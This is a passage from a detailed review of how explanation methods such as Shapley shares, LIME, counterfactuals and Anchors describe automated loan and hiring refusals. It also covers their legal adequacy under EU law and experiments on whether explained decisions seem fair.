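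*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes a version of the Shapley method for such notices that compares the applicant with a single reference profile. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined a procedure of this type that a US bank had proposed. The bank illustrated it with a strong profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the pass mark, because the notice should explain why the application failed and where it fell short of qualifying. That seems right, since an applicant who is 6 points short gains little from a comparison with people who passed easily.

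The shares add up exactly whichever reference the bank chooses, so the mathematics can't settle which reference to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes this point and a similar one about grouping. A bank may combine several entries into one reason, such as "revolving credit", but a large share for the group doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. The applicant would respond differently to each.

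### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation needs no comparison with other applicants. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, produced such explanations by searching for the changed application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small if the changed application's score f(x′) is near the target y′, here 50 points, and the second is small if the changed application is near the original x. The program raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target, so it finds a nearby application that the bank would approve. It can start from several random points and return several such applications.

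"Nearby" again requires a distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people typically are from the middle value of feature k. Dividing by it makes euros and years comparable. Suppose it is €8,000 for income, €4,000 for the loan and four years for the address. Earning €6,000 more is then a distance of 0.75, borrowing €4,000 less is a distance of 1, and staying six more years is a distance of 1.5. Income is the nearest change, and the text would be:

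> We refused your application because your yearly income was €28,000. With an income of €34,000, you would have got the loan.

This follows Wachter and colleagues' example, including the word "because", which is too strong since the loan amount could equally be called the cause.

At another bank, where customers' incomes vary less, the deviation for income might be €5,000. The extra €6,000 would then be a distance of 1.2, and the text would recommend a smaller loan instead. Barocas and colleagues object that such scales are arbitrary from the applicant's point of view, because how much other people's incomes vary has nothing to do with how hard it is for her to earn more. They would rather measure a change by the money, time or effort it takes, but admit that this differs from person to person and that a lender usually doesn't know it.

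The formula adds up plain differences rather than squared ones because plain differences tend to confine the change to one or two features, which keeps the text short. Squared differences tend to spread the change over more features. If the missed payment stays as it is, the nearest successful application by squared differences would have €3,300 more income, a loan about €1,240 smaller and ten more months at the address. An explanation listing these three changes would also be true, but harder to read and act on.

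Wachter and colleagues tried different distances on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test score and race. For one student, an unscaled squared distance gave an earlier grade average of 8.4, well outside the usual four-point scale. With the distance above, the grades stayed the same, and the program wrote a sentence saying that a test score of 34.9 would have led to an average prediction. For two black students, the sentences said that they would have needed a higher test score and to be white. Limiting the sentences to a list of changeable features would have hidden the model's use of race.

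The missed payment causes a more basic problem. If people have 0.25 missed payments on average, at least three-quarters of them have none, so the median absolute deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. The bank must then choose a scale by hand, and that choice determines whether any letter will ever include the sentence "without the missed payment, you would have got the loan". That sentence is the one most likely to make an applicant check whether she really missed the payment.

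The search also treats the features as independent, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, but changing one feature often changes another. If the applicant moves to another city for a job that pays €34,000, she loses her two years at the address and scores 48, so the bank refuses her again even though she did what the letter suggested. If she stays where she is and gets a raise of €5,000 after a year, she scores exactly 50. Barocas and colleagues make the same argument about length of employment, and add that if a letter doesn't mention a feature, the reader has no reason to keep it unchanged. A lender may also retrain its model before she applies again, which is why Wachter has argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise.

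Offering several changes solves part of the problem. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, asked 20 researchers which of eleven features in a home-loan model people could act on. The loan amount was among the top five, along with the length of the loan, the area of the property and the incomes of the applicant and co-applicant. Schoeffer and colleagues then wrote explanations with three counterfactuals, each of which changed one such feature. For the applicant here, a similar text would be:

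> You would have got the loan if you had asked for €8,000 instead of €12,000, or if your yearly income had been €34,000. You would also have got it without the missed payment on your record.

This is probably the most useful short text any of the methods can produce for her. It contains the change she can make today and gives her a reason to check her payment record. It still doesn't mention her address or explain how the bank calculates the score.

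### Anchors

Readers of a LIME text cannot tell how far it reaches, because "applications similar to yours" has no clear limits. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed if-then rules instead. An anchor is a set of conditions that the applicant meets and that almost always lead to the same decision, whatever the other entries are. Two numbers describe a rule A:

- Its precision is the proportion of sampled applications meeting A that get the same decision as the applicant.
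- Its coverage is the proportion of all sampled applications that meet A.

The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is, with high probability, at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The search starts with an empty rule and keeps adding the condition that most raises the estimated precision, until the precision is high enough. This can require running the model many times, and *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

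Suppose the bank refuses 80% of sampled applicants with an income of €28,000 or less and at least one missed payment. That is too few for an anchor. The method then adds the condition that the loan is €12,000 or more. Anyone who meets all three conditions has at most 42 points plus one for each year at the address, so they need at least eight years there to pass. If the bank refuses 97% of them, the rule is an anchor:

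> We refuse almost all applications from people who have a yearly income of €28,000 or less, ask to borrow €12,000 or more and have missed at least one payment.

This text gives the applicant definite information about how the bank treats other people, and it mentions the loan amount. But she might think she only needs to avoid one of the conditions to get the loan. If she asks for €11,000, the rule no longer applies to her, but she scores 45.5 and the bank still refuses her. An anchor gives sufficient conditions for a refusal and no information about anyone who doesn't meet them.

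Anchors can be very short in clear cases. In a model of loans from the website Lending Club, a credit score of 649 or less was enough by itself for the model to predict a bad loan. Ribeiro and colleagues note that borderline cases may need longer rules. This is a drawback, because applicants who were narrowly rejected have the most to gain from an explanation. Sovrano and colleagues gave Anchors the top rating for brevity but the lowest for stability, because its search also relies on random samples.

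These methods all examine how the model treats altered or similar applications. An applicant who finds the result implausible may have found an error, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the error could be about a similar applicant rather than her.

### Similar cases and group statistics

Binns and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that describe other people's outcomes. A case-based explanation presents the most similar case from the data that the model learned from. In their car-insurance example, a driver called Sarah reads about an earlier customer, Claire, who was about the same age, drove about as much and had an accident within a year. A version for the loan applicant might be:

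> Our decision draws on thousands of earlier loans. One customer in a very similar position failed to repay her loan. She earned €29,000, borrowed €12,000, had missed one payment and had lived at her address for three years.

An explanation that cites a similar earlier customer is easy to read and conveys the bank's concern in human terms. But the bank must choose a way to measure similarity. A worse problem is that most applicants who fall just short of a 90% threshold would have repaid, so the most similar earlier customer will usually have repaid too, which makes the refusal look like a mistake. If the bank looks instead for the most similar customer who failed to repay, it will always find one, even for an excellent applicant, so the example sounds like a reason but is not evidence of anything.

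Group statistics, which Binns and colleagues call demographic explanations, give the outcomes for people who share some characteristic with the applicant. With invented figures, such a text could be:

> We refused 60% of applicants with a yearly income between €25,000 and €30,000. We refused 70% of applicants with one missed payment.

The bank could write this from a list of past decisions, without running the model. The applicant belongs to many groups, and the bank chooses which to mention. She can't tell whether income led to the refusals in her income group, because people with low incomes may also have missed more payments. One participant interviewed by Binns and colleagues, told that 1.5% of women had had their accounts frozen, said, "That gives you nothing". Neither kind of text describes "the procedure and principles actually applied", so neither seems likely to satisfy the CJEU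 on its own.

### When one feature changes the effect of another

So far, every feature has had the same effect for everyone. Now suppose the bank doubles the penalty for missed payments on loans above €10,000. The applicant's missed payment now lowers her score by 16 points instead of 8, so her score falls from 44 to 36, leaving her 14 points short.

Near her application, each €1,000 of loan still costs 1.5 points. A LIME text that gives this slope suggests that she would have to borrow about €9,300 less (14 / 1.5 is about 9.3), leaving a loan of only €2,700. In fact, a cut of €4,000 is enough, as before, because the extra penalty of 8 points disappears once the loan is no longer above €10,000.

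The slope is correct for small changes but badly wrong for the larger change she needs. A wider sample would help somewhat. If the copies of her application are spread evenly over loans from €8,000 to €16,000, with equal weights and her other entries fixed, the slope is about 2.6 points per €1,000 and the suggested cut is about €5,300. The applicant would see one of these figures in her letter without being told that it depended on how wide the sample was.

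The Shapley method accounts for the doubled penalty but has to divide it. The extra 8 points go to the loan if the missed payment comes before it in the order, and mostly to the missed payment if the loan comes first. Averaged over all orders, with the average entries as the reference, the shares are −9 for the missed payment, −8 for the loan, −6 for income and −4 for the address. The top two reasons now include the loan amount, which happens to improve the text, but she still can't learn from it how much less she should borrow.

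Dividing a joint effect can also leave the most important facts out of the letter. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 units of risk, though neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives the first two factors 2 units each, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would reduce the risk by 4 units, more than correcting either named one. If the entry about credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

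Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not always work. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two entries is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would give neither entry any importance.

A counterfactual search handles the doubled penalty better, because it runs each changed application through the real model. It finds that a loan of €8,000 would be approved, which can be stated in one sentence. But that sentence would be the same under the original formula, so the applicant learns what to do without learning that a large loan makes a missed payment count double. That rule is surely one of the bank's "principles".

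### From numbers to words

Most letters don't print shares or slopes, so someone has to put them into words. Under the original formula, for example, a letter might say, "We refused your application mainly because of your income and your missed payment." Those two entries account for 12 of the 19 points between the applicant and the average, but the sentence would read the same if they accounted for 18. If the bank required "mainly" to mean at least half, it could use the word for the two together but not for either alone, since each accounts for less than a third.

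"Slightly" is more misleading. The loan accounts for 3 of the 19 points, so the bank could fairly write that the amount she asked for counted slightly against her. She would probably conclude that a smaller loan would help only slightly, when it would get her approved. She will take the word to mean her distance from approval, although it describes her distance from the average applicant.

A written reason can also fail to show whether more of something helps or hurts the applicant. The US commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". In the bank's formula more years are always better, so most readers would guess correctly. But Barocas and colleagues point out that a complex model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. Someone told only "length of employment" cannot know whether staying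 in their job would help or hurt.

Readers may still not understand an explanation that prints the numbers. In the interviews by Binns and colleagues, one participant saw that existing debts had lowered a loan applicant's score by 7 points and thought this was disproportionate. Another could not understand why the figures were so specific. "Minus 6" means little to someone who doesn't know the pass mark or what she is being compared with. Amounts in everyday units, such as "€4,000 less", work better because they need no further scale. This is an advantage of counterfactuals over shares, at least for features that have such units.

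### Templates and free text

A bank can put results into words using templates, which are fixed sentences with gaps for the figures. Wachter and colleagues used a program that did this for test scores and medical risks. US lenders have an official sample form with ready-made phrases, such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

With templates, the bank only has to check each one once. If "You would have got the loan if you had asked for [amount]" is correct whenever the program uses it, nobody has to read every letter. Two applicants with the same result also get the same text. But a ready-made phrase can misdescribe the calculation. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" suggests that the bank compared the applicant's income with her loan, when the formula adds points for income and separately subtracts points for the loan amount.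 The phrase might still lead her to ask for less, but she would have to guess how much.

Free text, whether an employee or a language model writes it, can deal with combinations. With the doubled penalty, it could say:

> Your missed payment counted double because you asked for more than €10,000. With a loan of €8,000, it would have counted only once and you would have got the loan.

This is clearer than anything the templates above would produce, and it includes a principle as well as a way to get the loan. A template could do the same only if somebody had anticipated this combination of features, and forty features form 780 pairs. But a writer without a template can also add that a short time at an address suggests unstable circumstances, which sounds like an explanation though nothing in the formula supports it. The bank could have software insert all the figures, but that would not prevent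 this error, because the claim contains no figures.

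## What analysis shows these explanations leave out

A letter whose figures are all correct can still leave out what the applicant needs. For the applicant with 44 points, for example, whether the loan amount was one of the top two reasons depended on whom the bank compared her with. Proofs and worked examples can show how serious such gaps are without testing readers.

### Why methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods give conflicting results for the same prediction. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

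The simplest of their measures is the proportion of top reasons that two explanations share:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

One of the applicant's two lists included income and the missed payment, and the other included the loan amount and the missed payment. The lists share one of their two features, so their agreement is 0.5. Stricter measures count a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists or pushes the result in the same direction.

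Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to several datasets, including one of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features and one about reoffending in the United States with seven. For a neural network trained on the reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was stronger in the loan data, perhaps because 20 features can be ordered in more ways than seven. But four of the six methods need access to the inside of the model, so much of this disagreement involves methods that a bank couldn't use on a black box.

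Explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong, because the methods measure different quantities. LIME estimates how the score changes near the application, while SHAP divides up the score's distance from an average. But the applicant receives one list of "main reasons" and can't know that another method would have produced a different one. The people who choose the method may also lack a good basis for their choice. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know.

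*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. The bank's choice of method would then matter less, but two methods can agree on a list that leaves out the loan amount.

### What a share of the score cannot reveal

Someone who reads that her income lowered her score by 6 points will probably conclude that a higher income would have raised it. This kind of inference can fail even with the bank's simple formula. A person who asks for €8,000 gets a share of +3 for the loan because the amount is below average, but asking for more would lower her score. A person who asks for the average amount, €10,000, gets a share of 0, but each €1,000 less would add 1.5 points.

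With a weighted sum, a reader who knows the averages can usually correct for this. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for more flexible models no such correction is reliable. A small example conveys the idea. Two banks both compare the applicant, who earns €28,000, with a reference customer who earns €34,000:

- At bank A, each extra €1,000 of income adds 1 point.
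- At bank B, each extra €1,000 costs 1 point up to an income of €30,000, and adds 2 points after that.

The reference customer's income is worth 6 points more than hers at both banks (at bank B, −2 + 8 = 6), so both letters give her income a share of −6. A raise to €30,000 would add 2 points to her score at bank A and subtract 2 points at bank B.

The theorem covers any rule for reading the share, including rules that involve guessing. Take the reader's worst-case chance of being right about models in which a higher income helps, and her worst-case chance for models in which it hurts. Then

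chance of being right if it helps + chance of being right if it hurts ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the share gives her no guaranteed advantage over guessing.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the method must be "complete", meaning that the shares add up to the difference from the reference, and "linear", meaning that a feature whose effect doesn't depend on the others gets a share based only on its own effect. SHAP is both. Second, the reference must include values outside the range the reader is asking about. If the reader asks about a raise to €30,000, for example, €34,000 is outside that range. Third, the type of model must be flexible enough to bend as bank B's does, which is true of neural networks but not of weighted sums.

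This worst-case result proves that a bank B is possible, but a bank can rule it out for income by building its model so that more income never lowers the score. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained neural networks on standard datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing at showing whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the model's output, and on simple tables of data LIME and other local methods could do better. The researchers took a high share as a sign that more of the feature would help, without checking whether the person was above or below average. That reading would often fail for the bank's simple formula too, so the experiment is weak evidence against SHAP when experts use it. But an applicant whose letter gives only "−6" would probably read it in much the same way.

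*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that shares for single features can also fail with very simple models when the features are correlated, and finds that giving shares to groups of features can solve the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of deciding exactly what the person wants to know, then running the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear.

### Who chooses among the true counterfactuals

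A counterfactual search runs the model on changed inputs, so "with a loan of €8,000, you would have been approved" is true. But many such sentences are true at once. The applicant would have been approved with any of the four single changes, with €3,000 more income and a loan €2,000 smaller, or with many other combinations.

The bank chooses which of these she reads, and it has an interest in the choice. If the letter mentions the missed payment, she may check her record and complain. If it mentions her income, she will probably try to earn more instead. Huang and Grote call choosing explanations that serve the decision-maker "explanation hacking", a term they take from the philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. A legal duty to tell the truth does not prevent it, because the explanation the bank chooses is still true.

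Requiring the explanation to state the main reason would not prevent this either. Kenji's lack of experience may have counted for more than his race, but to contest the decision he needs to know that his race counted too. An employer could instead test whether changing any feature it must not use would change the decision. Huang and Grote point out that it would have to test combinations too, because a black woman might still be rejected if only her race or only her gender were changed, but accepted if both were. Two yes-or-no features give three combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. A computer can run these tests and report only the combinations that change the result, but an employer that fears a lawsuit has little reason to run them.

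### When a decision is wrong

Even with the right counterfactual, the applicant has to show that the bank's decision was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues define mistakes by the decision-maker's own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so the normatively correct decision is to approve her if she would repay and refuse her otherwise. Since nobody can observe in advance whether she would repay, they add a weaker standard. A decision is epistemically correct if the bank would reach it by comparing the true probability for her true data, p(x), with its threshold. The bank actually uses its estimate, p̂(x̃), so its decision can differ from the correct one under either standard. They therefore distinguish four levels of error, ordered from the strongest ground for overturning a decision to the weakest.

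| Level | What is wrong | Example with a threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match what would happen | The bank refuses an applicant who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match the true probability for her true data | Her true probability is 0.93, but the bank estimates 0.86 and refuses |
| Somewhere contestability | The bank decides wrongly about someone with similar data | The bank approves a similar applicant whose true probability is 0.87 |
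| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimate is wrong for someone with similar data | The bank estimates 0.80 instead of 0.84 for a similar applicant, and would refuse either way |

If the recorded data are correct, an error at the second level implies one at the third, and an error at the third implies one at the fourth. Neither implication holds in reverse. The top level is separate. For example, the decision about someone with a true probability of 0.86 who would have repaid is normatively wrong but epistemically correct.

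These definitions don't cover people who think the threshold is too strict or that a criterion doesn't belong in a credit score. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on such ethical grounds, but set those grounds aside.

### Why the error may be someone else's

An explanation helps people find errors when it conflicts with what they expect. They may expect similar people to get the same decision, a higher income never to hurt, or certain facts to be enough for approval. Freiesleben and colleagues pair the first expectation with counterfactuals, the second with LIME and the third with Anchors. They prove that, under some technical conditions, a conflict reveals an error somewhere among cases similar to the applicant's. But they argue that even if the expectation is correct, the conflict does not show that the decision about the applicant was wrong.

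Their most striking example comes from the German loan data. A model refused someone who had asked for a loan of 1,344, and would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should hardly turn a refusal into an approval, so something is wrong. But the bank could reply that it should have refused the larger loan as well. (The example also comes from a poor model. It was right in 68% of cases, when approving everybody would have been right in about 70%.)

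They make the point precise with an artificial model. Each person has a single value x between 0 and 1, which is also their true probability of repaying. The model estimates this probability as 2x when x is at most 0.5 and as 2 − 2x when x is higher. The approval threshold is 0.5, so the model approves people with x between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses everyone else.

A counterfactual might compare a person at 0.20, whom the model refuses, with a neighbour at 0.26, whom it approves. The difference in treatment reveals an error, but the error was approving the neighbour, since both should have been refused. For someone at 0.60, LIME correctly shows that a higher x lowers the estimate. That relationship is absurd, and the estimate is indeed wrong at 0.80, but the model is right to approve this person and everyone nearby.

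The argument about Anchors is less convincing. The person in the example is at 0.55, and the anchor shows that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. This conflicts with a correct rule that people below 0.5 should be refused, but that rule doesn't apply to someone at 0.55. If it did, the rule alone would be enough to show that the decision was wrong, and the anchor would add nothing.

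Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a model's error on a similar case is very weak evidence that the decision is wrong, since most models make some such errors. That is right if the aim is to overturn the decision. But Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review. If a refused applicant would have been approved after asking for slightly more money, that seems a good reason for an employee to look at the file again.

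### Evidence about the applicant herself

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that do bear on the individual decision. The simplest is a wrong entry in her data. If the missed payment belongs to somebody else, her score rises from 44 to 52 and the bank should approve her. If the bank has recorded two years at her address instead of five, correcting the error raises her score only to 47, and the refusal stands. She needs her data, proof of the correct values, and a way to find out what the model would decide with them. The bank can hardly object to the model's decision on the corrected data without questioning its own model.

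Another kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but decide differently about one person. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 65 refuse the applicant while 35 approve her. If approval is correct, 65 of them are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 35 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her:

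chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This result assumes that her data are correct and that the bank has no reason to prefer the model it chose. The 35% is the chance that a randomly chosen model leads to a wrong decision about her, whichever way it goes, not the chance that this refusal was wrong. She can fairly argue that her result depended partly on luck, which is a strong reason for a review, but the bank can answer that most of the models refused her.

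The third kind is relevant information that the model never considered, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. A student accused of cheating could produce earlier drafts of her essay, and a loan applicant could produce a signed contract for a better-paid job. To support the use of such evidence, they prove that decisions based on more evidence are, on average, wrong no more often than decisions based on less. But the proof counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval as equally bad, which only fits a threshold of 50%. A bank that considers a bad loan nine times as costly as a missed good one should use a threshold of 90%, and the result then holds only if the errors are weighted in that ratio. In practice, the bank also has no model that includes the new contract, so the applicant has to persuade an employee that it matters enough to change the decision.

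According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all of this. The claim is strongest for the applicant's own data, which Article 15 covers expressly, and for extra evidence, which fits the right to express her point of view. A right to know how 100 other models would have decided goes much further. They base it partly on a recital about appropriate statistical procedures, and they concede that training the extra models would be a burden. They also say that the usual explanations should not count as an adequate effort to comply. That is stricter than the CJEU, which suggested something close to a counterfactual explanation for CK's case.

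### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote ask whether a counterfactual would reveal three kinds of problems with a decision: discrimination, a pattern that does not fit the person, and errors in data or calculation.

Their example of a pattern that doesn't fit is Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that he wouldn't have received this rating if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But it probably doesn't hold for Yaojun, who has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual is useful here because it helps him identify which of his medical facts matters, which Freiesleben and colleagues call his overruling evidence. He still needs to know a fair amount about iron, anaemia and his own illness to see the connection.

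Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her ratio of debt to income. If the bank's letter said she needed a ratio below a certain limit, and her real ratio was already below it, she would notice the mistake. If the letter mentioned her savings instead, she would not. Huang and Grote propose that the bank ask her to confirm the data it holds, which would catch errors that any reasonable number of counterfactuals could miss.

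For other cases, they propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Freiesleben and colleagues want something similar, and Bilodeau and colleagues reached a related conclusion mathematically. With five questions, the loan applicant could check how the decision would change if she asked for a smaller loan, had not missed the payment, or had lived at her address a year longer. The bank would no longer be the only one choosing which true statements she sees, and she could use facts about her life that the bank doesn't know.

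The limit is necessary because someone with unlimited questions might reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information about other people. But a person can waste the questions she has. Huang and Grote compare her with a patient who knows all his own habits but can't tell which of them is causing his headaches. A doctor would know what to ask, so Huang and Grote recommend similar help from case workers who understand the law, the subject and the statistics. They don't say how much cost is tolerable. Providing a case worker for every refused €10-a-month phone contract seems unlikely, though it seems more plausible for mortgages or jobs.

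### Scoring methods against the law

*How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) pairs five technical requirements for explanation methods with five legal ones. One technical requirement is that explanations should be equally faithful to the model for different groups. If a bank's letters described its model accurately for men but poorly for women, its explanations would be unfair even if its decisions were fair.

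They also hold that an explanation produced after the fact can never match the model completely. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give a reason in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*: if a simple stand-in matched a black box in everything, people could read the stand-in, and the model would no longer be a black box. This is a good argument about simplified copies such as LIME's, but it doesn't apply to a counterfactual, which reports what the real model does with one changed application. A counterfactual can be entirely faithful to the model and still leave out almost everything about how it works.

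Sovrano and colleagues turned their 1-to-5 ratings into compliance scores for the AI Act. For the right to an explanation in Article 86, they require an explanation to name only features that matter, to leave out none that do, to stay stable when the input changes slightly and to be short. They give resistance to manipulation half weight. They do not require the explanation to cover the model's full reasoning. SHAP scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors at 0.68. LIME gets 0.40 by the same formula.

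These scores depend heavily on judgment. ChatGPT made the first estimates, and the researchers then revised them all in light of the literature. They state that the results are not proof of compliance. Varying the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the rankings, but this does not test the ratings.

A bank should be especially careful about relying on SHAP's first-place ranking. SHAP has top marks for leaving out nothing that matters, but a feature with a share of zero can still change the decision, as the example of the loan of exactly €10,000 showed. The rating also applies only to the full list of shares. Once the bank cuts forty shares to two, the letter leaves out features that matter, so the rating no longer applies to what the applicant reads.

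### Explanation and justification

All these proposals try to give people better information about the model. Górski thinks this is the wrong goal for consumers. He distinguishes how someone arrives at a decision from how they justify it. A judge has to justify a ruling by giving the facts, the applicable law and an argument connecting them, but doesn't have to report which neurons fired or what went through their mind during the hearing. Górski thinks the weights and formulas that explanation methods produce are more like a report of the neurons than a justification, and that sending them to consumers is a "regulatory fiction" that satisfies the rules without helping anyone.

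He notes that a Polish court may rely on an expert witness's opinion but cannot justify its judgment simply by saying that the expert decided. He thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard. The EU guidelines on automated decisions partly support this view, because under them controllers should explain why the categories of data are pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. He also cites studies in which lawyers struggled with the output of explanation methods. In one, they had to interpret passages of text that a program had marked as important, which is a different task from reading a sentence about income and missed payments.

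The argument works well against a letter that lists many weights. It also fits the complaints about losing SCHUFA points for switching provider, which more detail about the calculation would not have answered.

But a justification can be sound and still hide what went wrong. Aisha's bank could write that people with high debts relative to their income often fail to repay. That is a good reason for a rule, but it does not help her unless the letter also gives the ratio the bank used. Kenji's employer could justify his rejection by his lack of experience, and only an examination of the model would reveal that he would have been hired if he were white. The comparison with judges fails here because an appeal court can check whether a judge's written reasons support the judgment, whatever the judge was privately thinking. Data-protection law is concerned with what the controller actually did with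 the data, so a persuasive argument that played no part in the decision is not enough.

Górski's conclusion is milder than his title, since he would keep the technical account alongside the justification. He suggests that language models could write such justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with fixed rules to guard against invented facts. But a language model can probably write a convincing justification for any decision, including a wrong one, so the bank would have to make sure that each reason in the text corresponds to something that affected the result.

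A letter can combine the two in a few sentences:

> We count missed payments because customers who have missed one are more likely to fall behind on a loan. Our records show that you missed a card payment in March. If you had not missed it, you would have got the loan.

The applicant can object that the payment was not hers, or that one late card payment is weak evidence of whether she would repay a loan. The bank could write the explanation's first sentence from its lending policy, but it has to run the model without the missed payment to write the last one.

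## Experiments on whether explained decisions seem fair

Researchers who show short explanations to lay readers often ask them whether the decision seems fair. The question comes from psychology, where studies since the 1970s have found that people care about how an organisation reaches a decision as well as whether it goes their way. Psychologists distinguish informational justice (whether the decision-maker explained the decision properly), procedural justice (whether the process was fair) and distributive justice (whether the person deserved the result). A thorough explanation helps people judge the process, and people who think the process was fair are more likely to think the result is fair.

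In a 2018 study, Binns and colleagues asked whether this also holds when a computer decides, and whether the type of explanation matters. The study gave later researchers a set of explanations to test.

### Choosing the explanations

Binns and colleagues began with legal writing about the GDPR and technical papers on explaining models. They kept only model-agnostic methods that could plausibly satisfy the GDPR's wording, and condensed these into four styles of explanation.

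| Style | Name in the study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Input influence | Existing debts count −7 towards a loan decision |
| Counterfactual | Sensitivity | With £2,000 more income, a man would have got a £5,000 loan |
| Similar case | Case-based | A driver much like Sarah had an accident within a year |
| Group statistics | Demographic | The bank has frozen the accounts of 1.5% of women |

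The legal half of this filter was an informed guess, seven years before the CJEU ruled in CK's case.

The texts gave some detail. In one, an insurer has denied Sarah its cheapest rate. She drives 800 miles a month and does a fifth of her driving at night. She reads that Claire, a similar customer who had an accident, drove 850 miles a month and made a quarter of her trips at night.

The researchers wrote all four styles as text to keep the format constant. But in informal trials, people mostly ignored the explanations and judged the story about the applicant. They paid attention to the explanations only when the researchers put each one in a dialog box, like a message from a computer program. A bank that puts its explanation in the third paragraph of a letter can't count on the same attention, so these experiments may overstate the effect of an explanation.

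The stories concerned loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and bank accounts frozen on suspicion of money laundering, and all ended badly for the person involved. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed with five statements: that they agreed with the decision, that they understood the process, that the factors were appropriate, that the process was fair, and that the person deserved the result. The first statement was included because people in the trials had used the others to say whether they agreed with the decision.

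### What readers objected to

In the first of three studies, 19 people in a small British city read 15 cases each and said what they were thinking. Some disliked the very idea of deciding by statistics. One complained that the system was "just simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignoring the man's actual ability. Another, who had read about a similar employee's poor performance, said this didn't mean the applicant would perform badly too. But some participants doubted that fairness was the right word for a computer that only does what someone tells it to.

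Participants also cared about whether the person could have done anything differently. One approved of a loan refusal because the explanation showed that the applicant would have succeeded with more income or a smaller loan. This participant thought the lender was right to "reject him, but give him alternatives". Decisions based on things outside a person's control seemed undeserved, and another participant pointed out that "you don't choose your gender".

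These comments suggest that counterfactuals should do well, at least when they mention something the person can change. Binns and colleagues tested this quantitatively in two online studies.

### One style or several

In the larger online study, 325 people formed five groups of 65. Each group read 12 cases, either with the same style of explanation throughout or with no explanation. (The researchers left out the overbooked flights, because nearly everyone in the interviews had thought those decisions very unfair.)

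The style of explanation made little difference, though it had a statistically significant effect on whether the factors seemed appropriate (p = 0.001) and, for loans only, on whether the process seemed fair (p = 0.046). Here p is the probability of differences at least this large if the styles all had the same effect. Because several statements and kinds of decision were tested, a single result of 0.046 is weak evidence.

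The other online study let 65 people compare. They read about someone whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, each giving its reasons in a different style. This time the style clearly mattered:

| Statement | Loans | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| The process was fair | p < 0.001 | p = 0.004 |
| The factors were appropriate | p = 0.02 | p < 0.001 |
| The person deserved the result | p < 0.001 | No significant effect |

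Case-based explanations did worst. Readers consistently rated them lower than counterfactual explanations on the decision process and the factors used and, for loan decisions, on whether the person deserved the result.

Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see the same style repeatedly stop noticing it and concentrate on the case. Readers may also have firm views about which features a company should use, and every style presented the same features. Most refused applicants get one letter, so the study with 325 people is closer to their situation, although they don't read twelve letters in a row. Someone who applies to several banks may well compare the letters they receive.

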